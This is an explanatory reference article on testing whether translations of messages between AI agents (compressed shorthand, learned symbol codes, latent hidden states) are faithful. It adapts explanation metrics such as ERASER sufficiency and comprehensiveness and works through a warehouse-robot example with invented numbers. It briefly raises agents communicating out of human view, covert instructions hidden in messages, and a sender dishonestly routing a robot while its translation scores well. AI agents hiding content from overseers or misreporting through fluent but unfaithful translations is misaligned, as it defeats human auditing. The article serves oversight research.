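# Using explanation-faithfulness metrics to judge translations of messages between AI agents

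## Agent messages, their translations, and what it means for a translation to be faithful

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM that works on a task, usually with a set role and some tools. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task and send one another messages. For example, a planner might send its plan to an agent that writes the code. The agent that produces a message is the sender, and the agent that acts on it is the receiver.

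Most messages between AI agents are in ordinary language that anyone can read. Others use codes, shorthand or the models' own internal numbers, because these often let models cooperate more efficiently and sometimes more accurately. A person who wants to follow such an exchange needs a translation into ordinary language. A translation can be fluent but wrong, and a reader who cannot read the original has no easy way to notice. Researchers who study explanations of model behaviour have faced a similar problem for years. They test explanations by removing parts of a text and checking whether the model's answer changes. The question is whether similar tests can also distinguish a faithful translation from one that is only fluent.

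### What agents send one another

The simplest message is plain text. For example, a planner proposes a strategy in English, a critic replies in English, and a coder revises the plan. Liu (2026) points out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of agent communication, that the transcript then also serves as an audit log.

Some agent messages are in compressed shorthand, which is text that isn't written for people to read. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, told models to compress documents as much as they could and to ignore human readability. In the shorthand version of a Chinese court judgment about a property sale, "Δ234≠挂靠(affil), unliable" stands for the appellants' claim that they had no affiliation with the developer and so owe nothing. University students answered fewer questions correctly from such shorthand than from the original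 passages, while the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed high. Pairs of agents that exchanged messages in this form used 39% to 44% fewer tokens and reached 96.6% to 99.7% of their usual score. Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, had models invent notations, each with a symbol table, a grammar and rules of use, and kept the ones that gave correct answers in few tokens.

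Learned symbols start with no meaning. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained a sender network to look at a picture, such as one of a giraffe, and produce six symbols from a set of 64. A receiver network got the symbols and a set of pictures, and had to pick out the giraffe. Training rewarded both networks when the receiver picked correctly, which gave the symbols a use. Separate training runs produce different codes.

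Latent messages consist of hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer of an LLM computes for every token as it processes text. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, built Interlat, in which one model writes a plan for a household task and passes on the final-layer hidden states behind the plan instead of its words. They could compress the message to eight hidden states and still get competitive results.

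A KV cache (key-value cache) is bulkier because it holds intermediate results for every token at every layer. A model keeps these so that it doesn't have to reprocess its whole input each time it adds a word. Passing the cache to another agent is closer to sharing a memory of a document than to sending a summary. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents LatentMAS, in which a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver pass caches down the line and only the solver writes text. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) presents C2C, which works between different models by using a small trained network to merge the sender's cache into the receiver's. In the paper's example, a coder tells a writer in words where to insert a passage. The writer puts it in the wrong place because the words fail to convey that a certain tag separates paragraphs,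 whereas the cache would have carried the position.

Agents can also send text and numbers together, as in *HyLaT* (2026), where they use both when they reply. A person who reads only the text may therefore miss part of the message.

### Convincing or accurate

According to Liu, readable messages matter for debugging, safety review and alignment auditing (checking that a system pursues the aims its developers intended). Pei and colleagues concede that compact notations could make human auditing harder, and they suggest having a smaller model write a readable explanation for the final output. However, that explanation might not describe what happened between the agents.

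*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes how convincing people find an explanation (plausibility) from how accurately it represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction (faithfulness). As an example of plausibility without faithfulness, the paper describes a text generator added to a model and trained on explanations people have written. The generator learns to produce explanations people would accept, but nothing guarantees that they match what the model did. A translator of agent messages can easily be a component of this kind. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

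Two of their rules for testing are directly relevant to translations. People should not grade faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. A test also should not rely on correct answers that people supplied, because those reflect what the model should have done.

Because no dictionary exists for the agents' symbols, Levy and colleagues scored each English translation mainly by its resemblance to captions that people had written for the same picture. In the hardest version of their game, all ten pictures might show giraffes. The receiver still picked the right one 70.5% of the time, compared with 13.6% with random messages, so the symbols must convey more than "giraffe". A translation such as "a giraffe in a field" could match the captions fairly well but miss that extra information.

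Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation, so there will always be some input on which it doesn't match the model. They argue instead for assessing how faithful an explanation is on particular tasks and inputs. A translation that compresses thousands of numbers into one sentence should be judged the same way.

### Faithful to what?

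An explanation should clearly be faithful to the model's reasoning, but a translation of a message could be faithful to any of three things. The first is what the sender encoded, meaning the facts, plan or estimate from which it built the message. The second is everything a capable reader could recover from the message. The third is the part of the content that changes what the receiver does.

A lookup task in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) separates what a message contains from how well the receiver uses it. The sender has a service manual, a table of up to 1,024 yes-or-no decisions, and the receiver knows which error code has come up. The sender does not know the code, so it sends the table as a string of hexadecimal digits. Under a tight length limit, the message holds only the first part of the table. With 256 tokens, the whole table fits. The receiver, a 27-billion-parameter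 Qwen model, then had everything it needed but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. Given the same messages and prompts but more room to reason, it answered all 25 correctly.

For one of the three failures, an English translation that listed all 1,024 decisions would be true to the message. A translation that said "The answer for this code is yes", where the table has "no", would match what the receiver acted on but misreport the message. A test that compares translations with the receiver's behaviour would favour the false translation. If the length limit had cut the table short, a translator with access to the manual could also list rows that the sender never sent.

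The loss between sender and message can be total. Another of Chu and Shen's examples has one agent that knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered, and a second agent that knows which type arrived. If each reports only its own probability that the two match, each correctly reports 50% whatever it has seen. Chu and Shen put a number on such losses:

$$\Delta_P = R^*(P^*) - R^*(U)$$

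Here $R^*$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor could reach (log loss penalises a forecast for giving low probability to what then happens), $P^*$ is the reported probabilities, and $U$ is the evidence the agents hold. For the connectors, $\Delta_P$ is $\log 2$, or one bit, which is all the information in the answer. "The customer ordered type A" would correctly describe what the sender knows but would mistranslate "50%".

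What a message conveys also depends on which model reads it. Zhu and colleagues had several models answer questions about long documents from shorthand that the models had written. Kimi got 68.7% right from its own shorthand, while Claude got 76.6% right from Kimi's. Their scores on the original text were close, 93.0% and 94.9%, so general reading skill probably explains only a small part of the gap. A translator built on the stronger reader could therefore report content that the actual receiver does not use.

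*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) adopts two terms from Lowe and colleagues that research on trained agents has used since at least 2019. Positive signaling means that the message depends on the sender's state, and positive listening means that the receiver's behaviour depends on the message. Lowe and colleagues showed that popular measures can confirm signaling when there is no listening. Evidence of signaling also needs careful interpretation when messages are latent. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* reports that hidden states contain information about whether an answer is correct, including in single agents that communicate with nobody. A translator could therefore extract this information accurately without translating anything the agents told each other. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), however, receivers did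 change their answers when the sender's fact changed.

The right target depends on why someone wants the translation. An investigator asking why an agent deleted a database needs to know what the receiver used from the message. A reviewer looking for covert instructions should want everything the message carries, including what this receiver didn't use, because a different receiver might act on it later. Someone checking whether the sender reported honestly needs to know what the sender encoded. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition fits the receiver's use best because it emphasizes the reasoning behind a prediction, and the tests developed around that definition are also biased toward the receiver's use.

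### Tests for text that the model reads

Those tests suit explanations that point to words in the model's input. If an explanation attributes a negative verdict on a film review to the words "dull" and "overlong", an experimenter can erase them, run the model again and see whether the verdict changes. Sufficiency scores the change when only the chosen words are kept, and comprehensiveness scores it when only those words are removed. (Chu and Shen use "sufficiency" differently, for whether a message format preserves the information a decision needs.) In truncation tests, the experimenter cuts the model's written reasoning short and checks whether the final answer changes. All of these procedures alter text that the model reads.

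The receiver of an agent message never reads the translation. Suppose a latent message leads an agent to open a drawer, and the translator renders it as "the key is in the drawer". Deleting "drawer" from the translation doesn't change what the agent does, because it still receives the same numbers. A comprehensiveness score computed this way would be zero whether the translation was perfect or fabricated. The experimenter has to change what the receiver gets instead. They can edit the message itself, which requires knowing which of its numbers correspond to "drawer", or they can turn the edited sentence back into a message, in which case any re-encoding errors also affect the score.

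Shorthand is an easier case, since its receiver is an LLM that also reads English and can take the translation directly. Even so, an accurate translation may not help the receiver as much as the original message. On household tasks of a familiar type, Interlat's 7-billion-parameter receiver succeeded 70.5% of the time with hidden states. It succeeded 64.3% of the time with the sender's own written plan instead, not far above the 62.1% that Du and colleagues recorded with no message. That plan is about as good a translation as anyone could hope for. The drop may mean that the hidden states held information the plan lacked, or only that a receiver trained on hidden states makes poor use of text. Anyone who scores a translation by feeding it to the receiver will face the same ambiguity.

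A usable test has to detect both omissions, where the translation leaves out content that the message has, and inventions, where it adds content that the message lacks. Levy and colleagues' translations generally captured the main objects in a picture but lost the fine detail. Their method could also produce inventions, because the translator learned from English image captions and can supply a plausible field or fence whether or not any symbol stands for one. Behavioural tests are probably better at finding omissions than inventions. If a translation drops something the receiver needed, the receiver should perform worse when working from the translation. An invented detail that the receiver ignores wouldn't affect its performance, but could still badly mislead a human auditor.

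Nobody seems to have tried these tests on translated agent messages. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no study that applies sufficiency or comprehensiveness to them. None of the searches was specific to truncation, so it is less certain that no study has used it. The closest evidence comes from explanations of text classifiers, translations of learned codes, experiments that swap one latent message for another, and attempts to describe a single model's internal states in words.

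## The ERASER benchmark: sufficiency and comprehensiveness applied to a translated message

The ERASER benchmark uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness to score rationales, which are subsets of the input words that supposedly account for a model's output. A translation is not a subset of the message's words, so computing either score requires extra steps, and errors in those steps can produce the same scores as a bad translation.

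### From deleting words to scoring rationales

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, set words, single dimensions of word vectors, and hidden units to zero and measured how much less likely the correct label became. In film reviews, the most damaging deletions included "masterpiece" and "dreadful". Some deletions improved the model's prediction, such as removing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

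Researchers working on images had already found a way to score a whole ranking. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) starts with a heatmap of the regions that supposedly mattered to a classifier, destroys those regions from most to least relevant, and tracks the fall in the classifier's score. If the regions are destroyed in the reverse order, the score should hold steady for a long time. The gap between the two curves indicates how good the heatmap is, but it also depends on how well the procedure removes a region without adding spurious structure.

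The terms "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness" reached ERASER from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). In that work, one network picks words from a text and a second network has to predict the label from those words alone. Write $X$ for the text, $Y$ for the label, $R$ for the chosen words, $R^c$ for the leftover words and $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A good rationale then satisfies

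$$p(Y \mid R) = p(Y \mid X) \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(Y \mid R^c) \ge H(Y \mid R) + h$$

for some constant $h$. The equation on the left is sufficiency. The two networks can satisfy it by cheating: one highlights a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one, and the other learns the code. For a review that compared a beer to swamp water, one such system chose ". looks", "no" and "no". The inequality on the right is comprehensiveness, and it rules this out because the leftover words, such as "pretty gross", still give the label away. Comprehensiveness therefore began partly as a defence against private codes, which can also develop between a translator and the encoder that turns its words back into a message.

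DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these conditions into scores for a model that has already finished training. Their benchmark collects seven datasets, including film reviews, clinical-trial articles and factual claims, in which people marked the passages that support each label. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to the class $j$ it predicted for text $x$, let $r$ be the rationale, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text without it. Then

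$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

A faithful rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without it, and low sufficiency, because the model stays almost as confident with the rationale alone. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a lower score means a more sufficient rationale. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident when the rationale was removed.

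Many explanation methods give every token an importance score and leave the cut-off open. DeYoung and colleagues therefore borrowed the averaging idea from the image work. They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the drops:

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|B|} \left[ m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j \right]$$

Here $B$ is the set of cut-offs and $r_k$ holds the tokens up to the $k$th one. They average sufficiency the same way. For comparison, they also score random rankings of the tokens. On film reviews, with the same classifier throughout, they got these results:

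| Source of the importance scores | Agreement with passages people marked | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME (a simple model fitted to the classifier's responses to altered texts) | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The ranking of the three real methods by agreement with people is the reverse of their ranking by comprehensiveness. This is the gap between plausibility and faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

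The random row also gives a baseline for reading the scores. A comprehensiveness of 0.187 is well above the 0.058 for random deletion, though it looks poor on its own. On the clinical-trial articles, where the classifier itself did badly, attention scored −0.002 and random deletion −0.001, so the metric did not distinguish between them. With a receiver that mostly ignores its messages, good and bad translations would probably both score near zero. DeYoung and colleagues called measuring faithfulness an open question and presented their metrics as a first attempt.

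### A baseline for doing nothing, and softer deletions

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) noticed in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* that an empty explanation can get an excellent sufficiency score. Their model for spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments predicted "no attack" when given an empty input, so any rationale, including a blank one, was sufficient for a harmless comment.

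Their remedy is to measure what the whole text contributes. Write $\hat y$ for the predicted class and $\varnothing$ for an empty input. The "null difference" is

$$N = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid \varnothing)$$

and, with the drops written as in ERASER, the normalised scores simplify to

$$\text{NormSuff} = 1 - \frac{p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid r)}{N}, \qquad \text{NormComp} = \frac{p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus r)}{N}$$

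Carton and colleagues count negative drops as zero and keep both sufficiency and comprehensiveness between 0 and 1, and higher is now better for both. After normalisation, the rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than a blank input.

They also found that the scores depend heavily on the model. On five of six datasets, rationales marked by people were less sufficient for RoBERTa, their most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests. Scores sometimes kept fluctuating during training after accuracy had settled. Presumably, updating the receiving agent could also change a translation's score even if the message and translation stayed the same, so scores from different receivers are not comparable.

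Another complaint about ERASER's metrics is that they treat all the selected words alike. If two methods both pick "like" and "movie" as the most important words but disagree about which matters more, they get the same score. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, replaced deletion with partial masking. A model represents each token $i$ as a vector $\mathbf{x}_i$, and an explanation method gives it an importance $a_i$ between 0 and 1. The soft versions randomly zero some elements of the vector:

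$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \mathbf{x}_i \odot \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{e}_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q)$$

Each element is kept with probability $q$. Soft sufficiency sets $q = a_i$, so important tokens keep most of their elements. Soft comprehensiveness sets $q = 1 - a_i$, so they lose most of them. The rest of the calculation follows Carton and colleagues.

Zhao and Aletras counted how often each metric ranked a real explanation above random importance scores for the same text. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the hard version, and soft sufficiency did so 46.2% of the time, compared with 34.9%. The soft versions are clearly better, but a coin toss would get 50%. Ties count as failures, which may partly explain the low rates. Even so, one such score for one message is weak evidence of faithfulness.

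*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) has since applied the soft metrics to six generative language models with roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reports each result as the logarithm of its ratio to a random baseline, so zero means no better than chance. On a set of factual completions, last-layer attention weights averaged −0.04, while the paper's own method averaged 1.81.

Latent messages consist of vectors, which soft masking can work on directly. But soft masking also needs an importance score for each vector, and a translation such as "take the crate to dock 3" doesn't assign scores to the sender's hidden states.

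### The two scores rebuilt for a translation

The following versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness are this reference's own construction. Let $M$ be the message, $T$ its translation and $a$ the action that the receiver most probably takes after getting $M$. Let $\text{Enc}(T)$ be the re-encoded translation, meaning the translation turned back into the agents' own format. Let $M_{-T}$ be the original message after someone has neutralised whatever the translation mentions. Then

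$$\text{translation sufficiency} = p(a \mid M) - p(a \mid \text{Enc}(T))$$

$$\text{translation comprehensiveness} = p(a \mid M) - p(a \mid M_{-T})$$

The receiver's instructions and surroundings stay the same throughout. As in ERASER, a good translation should score low on sufficiency and high on comprehensiveness. ERASER also averages scores over rationale lengths. As a loose counterpart, the translator could write a headline, a sentence and a paragraph, and the experimenter could average their scores.

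Measuring a translation's sufficiency requires an encoder that turns the translation back into a message the receiver can use. If the agents exchange latent messages, the encoder must produce vectors. If they use shorthand, an encoder may not be necessary.

The closest precedent comes from free-text explanations, which often contain words that aren't in the input. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) built a new input from each explanation and checked whether the model still made the same prediction. One task was to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. A model had labelled one pair "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, it switched to "entailment", so the stated reason was not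 enough to produce the original answer. The original hypothesis also said that the people were about to enter a work building, which the premise never mentions. That is probably a better reason for "neutral", but the explanation left it out.

Rebuilding inputs was often impossible. On this task, Atanasova and colleagues relied on explanations that followed set templates, such as "X is the same as Y", and could rebuild the input in only 39% to 45% of cases. On another task, which was to identify which of two sentences defies common sense, they could rebuild every input by replacing the sensible sentence with the explanation, and 23% to 40% of explanations failed the test. They found no way to rebuild inputs for a third dataset, of commonsense questions. An encoder for agent messages could also fail on some translations, and a test that covers only the ones that are easy to encode may make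 the translator look better than it is.

For a system such as Interlat, the obvious encoder is the sender itself. In the design by Du and colleagues, a small trained adapter rescales the sender's hidden states, which then reach the receiver between two marker tokens. An experimenter could force the sender to output the translation word for word and collect the hidden states it produces. But those states also reflect everything else in the sender's context. If its instructions still mention dock 3, a translation that leaves out the dock might re-encode into a message that contains it, and the experimenter would miss the omission. Removing the instructions prevents this, but the resulting states may be unlike any the receiver was trained on, in which case its response may be arbitrary.

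One way to avoid the encoder is to show the translation to a different model and ask it what the receiver will do. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues do something similar with rationales. They give a 70-billion-parameter judge the top half of the words in a prompt and see whether it can complete the sentence. They rightly class this as a test of plausibility. For example, a judge hardly needs more than the name to complete a prompt about the sport LeBron James plays professionally. Similarly, a judge with knowledge of how warehouses work might predict the receiver's action correctly from a poor translation. Testing what a listener comes to believe is a more careful alternative.

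Measuring translation comprehensiveness requires a map from the words of the translation to parts of the message. Deleting a few hidden states usually won't work, since one state can carry several pieces of information and one piece can be spread over several states. Concept erasure is an attempt to remove a particular kind of information from a model's internal vectors. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes one method, which trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats. For a message, the experimenter would collect many examples that name different docks, train classifiers to tell the docks apart, and remove the directions they use.

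Erasure can remove too little. *Inference Dynamics* points out that a concept may become almost undetectable to a linear classifier and still affect the model's decision, because other parts of the network may encode it nonlinearly or already have used it. Erasure can also remove too much. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) reports that some neurons' activations overlap considerably across concepts, so suppressing one concept can damage another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) counts an erasure as successful if the model loses the specific ability tied to the concept and its other behaviour stays the same.

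All of these faults affect the translation's score. If the encoder garbles a correct translation, the receiver does the wrong thing and the translation looks inadequate. If the encoder leaks information from the sender's context, a translation with gaps looks complete. Weak erasure makes a correct translation seem to describe something the receiver didn't use. Excessive erasure can make a bad translation look better than it is. For example, if "drive slowly" is an invention but erasing it also removes the dock number, the receiver changes course and the invention looks important.

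Some checks would reduce these problems. An experimenter could first run the encoder on plain orders, one for each dock, and see whether the receiver follows them. For the erasure step, the experimenter could compare the result with that of removing a random direction of the same size, much as ERASER compares against random rankings. Carton and colleagues also retrained classifiers on rationales alone. This raised accuracy significantly on one dataset, so part of the earlier loss there came from the unfamiliar format. Retraining a receiver on re-encoded translations could similarly show whether format is the problem, although the retrained receiver would be a different model from the one under study.

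### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a planner sends a warehouse robot a latent message with two orders: take the crate to dock 3, then recharge. The warehouse has four docks. A translator translates the message as "take the crate to dock 3". All the numbers in this example are invented.

| What the robot receives | P(dock 3) | P(recharges) |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 0.92 | 0.88 |
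| The re-encoded translation | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The re-encoded translation plus "the crate is fragile" | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The original message with the dock neutralised | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| The original message with only one of two copies of the dock neutralised | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| No message | 0.25 | 0.10 |

For the choice of dock, the translation does very well. Its sufficiency drop is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02, and its comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.27 = 0.65. Erasing the dock from the message doesn't change how often the robot recharges, so the erasure also meets the criterion in *Causal Abstraction*. The message as a whole raises the probability of dock 3 by 0.67, from 0.25 to 0.92, and normalising by this null difference gives scores of about 0.97 for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

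A faulty encoder could distort this result. If it confused dock numbers and left P(dock 3) at 0.40, the sufficiency drop would be 0.52. A reader could not tell from that figure alone whether the encoder had confused the docks or the translator had named the wrong one.

The normalisation matters if the robot has a habit. Suppose it usually works at dock 3 and goes there 90% of the time with no message. A blank translation then has a drop of only 0.02, the same as the correct one. The null difference is also 0.02, so both get a normalised sufficiency of zero. That score would be unfair as a verdict on the correct translation, but it shows that we can't use the robot's choice of dock to tell good translations of this message from bad ones.

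The omission is serious, but the dock scores don't reveal it. The robot recharges 88% of the time after the original message and 10% of the time after the translation, but the experimenter sees this only by measuring recharging, and an auditor may not know in advance what to measure. Scoring the receiver's whole response partly solves this problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) computes both ERASER scores from the log-probability of a language model's answer, and the method extends to longer responses because the log-probabilities of successive words add up. If the robot's two choices are independent, "dock 3, then recharge" has a probability of about 0.81 after the message and 0.09 after the translation, which makes the omission obvious. This method would still miss the omission of an order that takes effect tomorrow, because today's response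 wouldn't depend on it.

Suppose the translator adds "the crate is fragile", which the message never mentioned. The robot handles every crate the same way, so the addition changes neither its behaviour nor the sufficiency score. Comprehensiveness doesn't detect the addition either, because the message contains nothing about fragility to neutralise. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) similarly argues that a false clause in a description of a model's internal state can pass a sufficiency test if the rest of the description is enough to identify the state.

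Carton and colleagues offer a way to at least find suspicious clauses. They remove more and more words at random from a rationale and plot how quickly the scores fall. If sufficiency falls slowly, many of the words are irrelevant or redundant. For a translation, one could drop a clause at a time and re-encode the rest. Dropping "take the crate to dock 3" makes the robot go back to choosing docks at random, while dropping "the crate is fragile" changes nothing. But nothing would change either if the message really did contain a warning about fragility that this robot ignores. So the procedure can list clauses for a person to check by other means, but it can't identify which ones the translator made up.

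In the most worrying row of the table, the message encodes the dock twice. Neutralising one copy leaves P(dock 3) at 0.91, so a correct translation gets a comprehensiveness of 0.01 and seems irrelevant. The same thing happens with ordinary text, as in an abusive comment studied by Carton and colleagues, where the annotator had marked one personal attack and missed another. The marked words scored 1.0 for sufficiency and 0.001 for comprehensiveness, on a scale where higher is better for both.

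Latent messages may be even more redundant. Li and colleagues found that a single dimension of one type of word vector dominated almost every task they tested. When they removed it and retrained the model, another dimension took over, and removing both and retraining didn't reduce performance. In the higher layers of their networks, importance was spread more evenly, so the final decision depended less on any one unit. Interlat's messages come from a final layer and still work after heavy compression, which suggests that the longer versions contain a lot of repetition. An experimenter should expect some correct translations to score near zero, and should retrain the dock classifier after each removal to check for other copies of the same information.

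A small sufficiency drop with almost no comprehensiveness can thus occur either because the message repeats itself or because the receiver would have done the same thing without the message. The null difference distinguishes the two cases. It is 0.67 for the robot that received the dock number twice and 0.02 for the robot that acted out of habit.

### Choosing between metrics that disagree

The two scores can also conflict even when nothing has malfunctioned. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for ordinary explanations by constructing a small model. It compares sufficiency and comprehensiveness with a third metric, infidelity, which applies to explanations that assign each feature a number. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the changes those numbers predict and the changes that occur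 when the input is altered.

Their model has four features that can be on or off, and its score is 20 when all four are on. Turning off feature 1 alone costs 12 points, and turning off feature 2, 3 or 4 alone costs 3, 2 or 1. Shanklin and colleagues score three explanations of the same output, using each explanation's top two features as its rationale:

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
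|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. The one that ranks features 1 and 2 highest exactly predicts the effect of changing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But those two features produce only 1 of the 20 points by themselves, so it has the worst sufficiency. The explanation that ranks features 2 and 3 highest has the best sufficiency, and the one that ranks features 3 and 4 highest has the best comprehensiveness. The model isn't especially strange, since turning a feature on never lowers its score.

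A constructed example shows that reversals are possible, but not how common they are. Some evidence suggests that metrics also disagree in practice. In Zhao and Aletras's experiments, soft comprehensiveness separated explanations from random scores most often when the explanations came from a method called DeepLIFT. Hard comprehensiveness did almost its worst on that method. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two faithfulness metrics to select explanations that models had written of their own answers. The metrics disagreed substantially, which affected which explanations they selected and how much those explanations helped as examples in a prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several metrics for written reasoning on two models that were predicted to differ in faithfulness. Every metric detected a difference, but one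 that measures how necessary the reasoning is put the models in the wrong order.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to claim, and they don't conclude that one of the metrics must be the right one. Highlighting a word could mean that the prediction depends on it, or that the word is enough to support the prediction. For a given model, one of these claims can be true and the other false, so the choice between them needs to be justified by how people will use the explanation.

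They apply this to the notices US lenders must send to people whose credit applications they reject. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One bank's proposed method splits joint effects equally, so the short history and the heavy use get 2 points each. A notice with room for two reasons would then list late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the unlisted problems would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. This counts against the method if the notice is meant to help people find errors in their records, but the method is easier to defend if the notice is meant to divide responsibility for the rejection.

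Their analysis covers feature scores and rationales, not translations, but the same reasoning seems to apply. A company might want people to be able to read all traffic between its agents, and so pass on only the re-encoded translations. It would then need to know whether the receiver acts the same way on a translation as on the original. Sufficiency measures this directly if the company scores whole responses. The score should include the encoder's errors here, because the encoder is part of the system the company will run.

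An investigator who wants to know why the robot went to dock 3 is instead asking whether it would have gone elsewhere without that part of the message. Comprehensiveness for that one action is the better choice, and the missing recharge order hardly matters. The investigator needs to rule out duplicates of that part of the message before concluding from a low score that the translation is wrong.

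A high comprehensiveness score could falsely reassure a reviewer looking for hidden instructions. The translation "take the crate to dock 3" scores 0.65 but omits an order. A better test is to erase everything the translation mentions from the message, then compare the robot's behaviour with its behaviour when it gets no message. In the example, the robot would still recharge 88% of the time after the erasure, compared with 10% with no message, so something in the message remains untranslated. This test depends on how well the erasure works, and it misses instructions meant for another agent or a later occasion.

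Averaging the two scores would hide these differences. Researchers could also easily try several metrics and publish the most flattering one. Anyone who reports a translation score should therefore choose the metric before seeing the results, and report which behaviour they measured, what the receiver does without a message, and how well the encoder and the erasure worked on messages with known content. Neither score shows whether the sender reported honestly, because both measure only what the receiver does. If the planner knew that dock 3 was closed and sent the robot there anyway, the translation "take the crate to dock 3" could still get excellent scores.

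## Translating Neuralese: judging a translation by what the listener comes to believe

A translation can tell the listener enough to choose one action and still leave them with a false belief about what the sender said. An older approach tests that belief directly. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) trained pairs of neural networks to play cooperative games in which they could send each other vectors of 64 numbers, a code the paper calls "neuralese". In one game, each network drives a car through the same junction without seeing the other car. The networks learn to avoid collisions, but someone looking at the vectors can't tell whether they encode the cars' coordinates or only signal when a car enters or leaves the junction.

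Machine translation normally learns from texts that exist in both languages, but nobody knows both English and neuralese well enough to write them. A person and a network may also choose to mention different things in the same situation, so pairing their messages doesn't solve the problem. Andreas and colleagues instead treat a message and a sentence as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same belief about the world.

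### Belief or action

"Translating Neuralese" compares listeners' beliefs rather than their actions, and it gives an example to show why. Suppose there are three shapes: a large hexagon, a small shape with many sides, and a large shape with few sides. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only the words "many" and "few". A listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape the speaker has in mind.

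A translator rendering "hexagon" in the poorer language can choose "many" or "few". The true word, "many", leaves the listener guessing about the size. "Few" is false, but it guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever, because the only shape with few sides is large. A translator that optimises for the listener's action will therefore choose the false word. Andreas and colleagues wanted people to form true beliefs about what the networks were doing, so they compared beliefs instead.

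Write $x_a$ for what the speaker observes, $x_b$ for what the listener observes, and $z$ for a message. If the listener knows how often speakers send $z$ in each situation, Bayes' rule gives its belief about the speaker's situation:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a')\, p(x_a', x_b)}$$

The score for translating $z$ as $z'$ is the average distance between the two beliefs, over the contexts in which both would be used:

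$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z, X_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', X_b)\big) \mid z, z' \right]$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. The best translation has the lowest $q$. For "hexagon", a listener who hears "many" gives the hexagon a probability of one half, so the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A listener who hears "few" gives the hexagon a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite.

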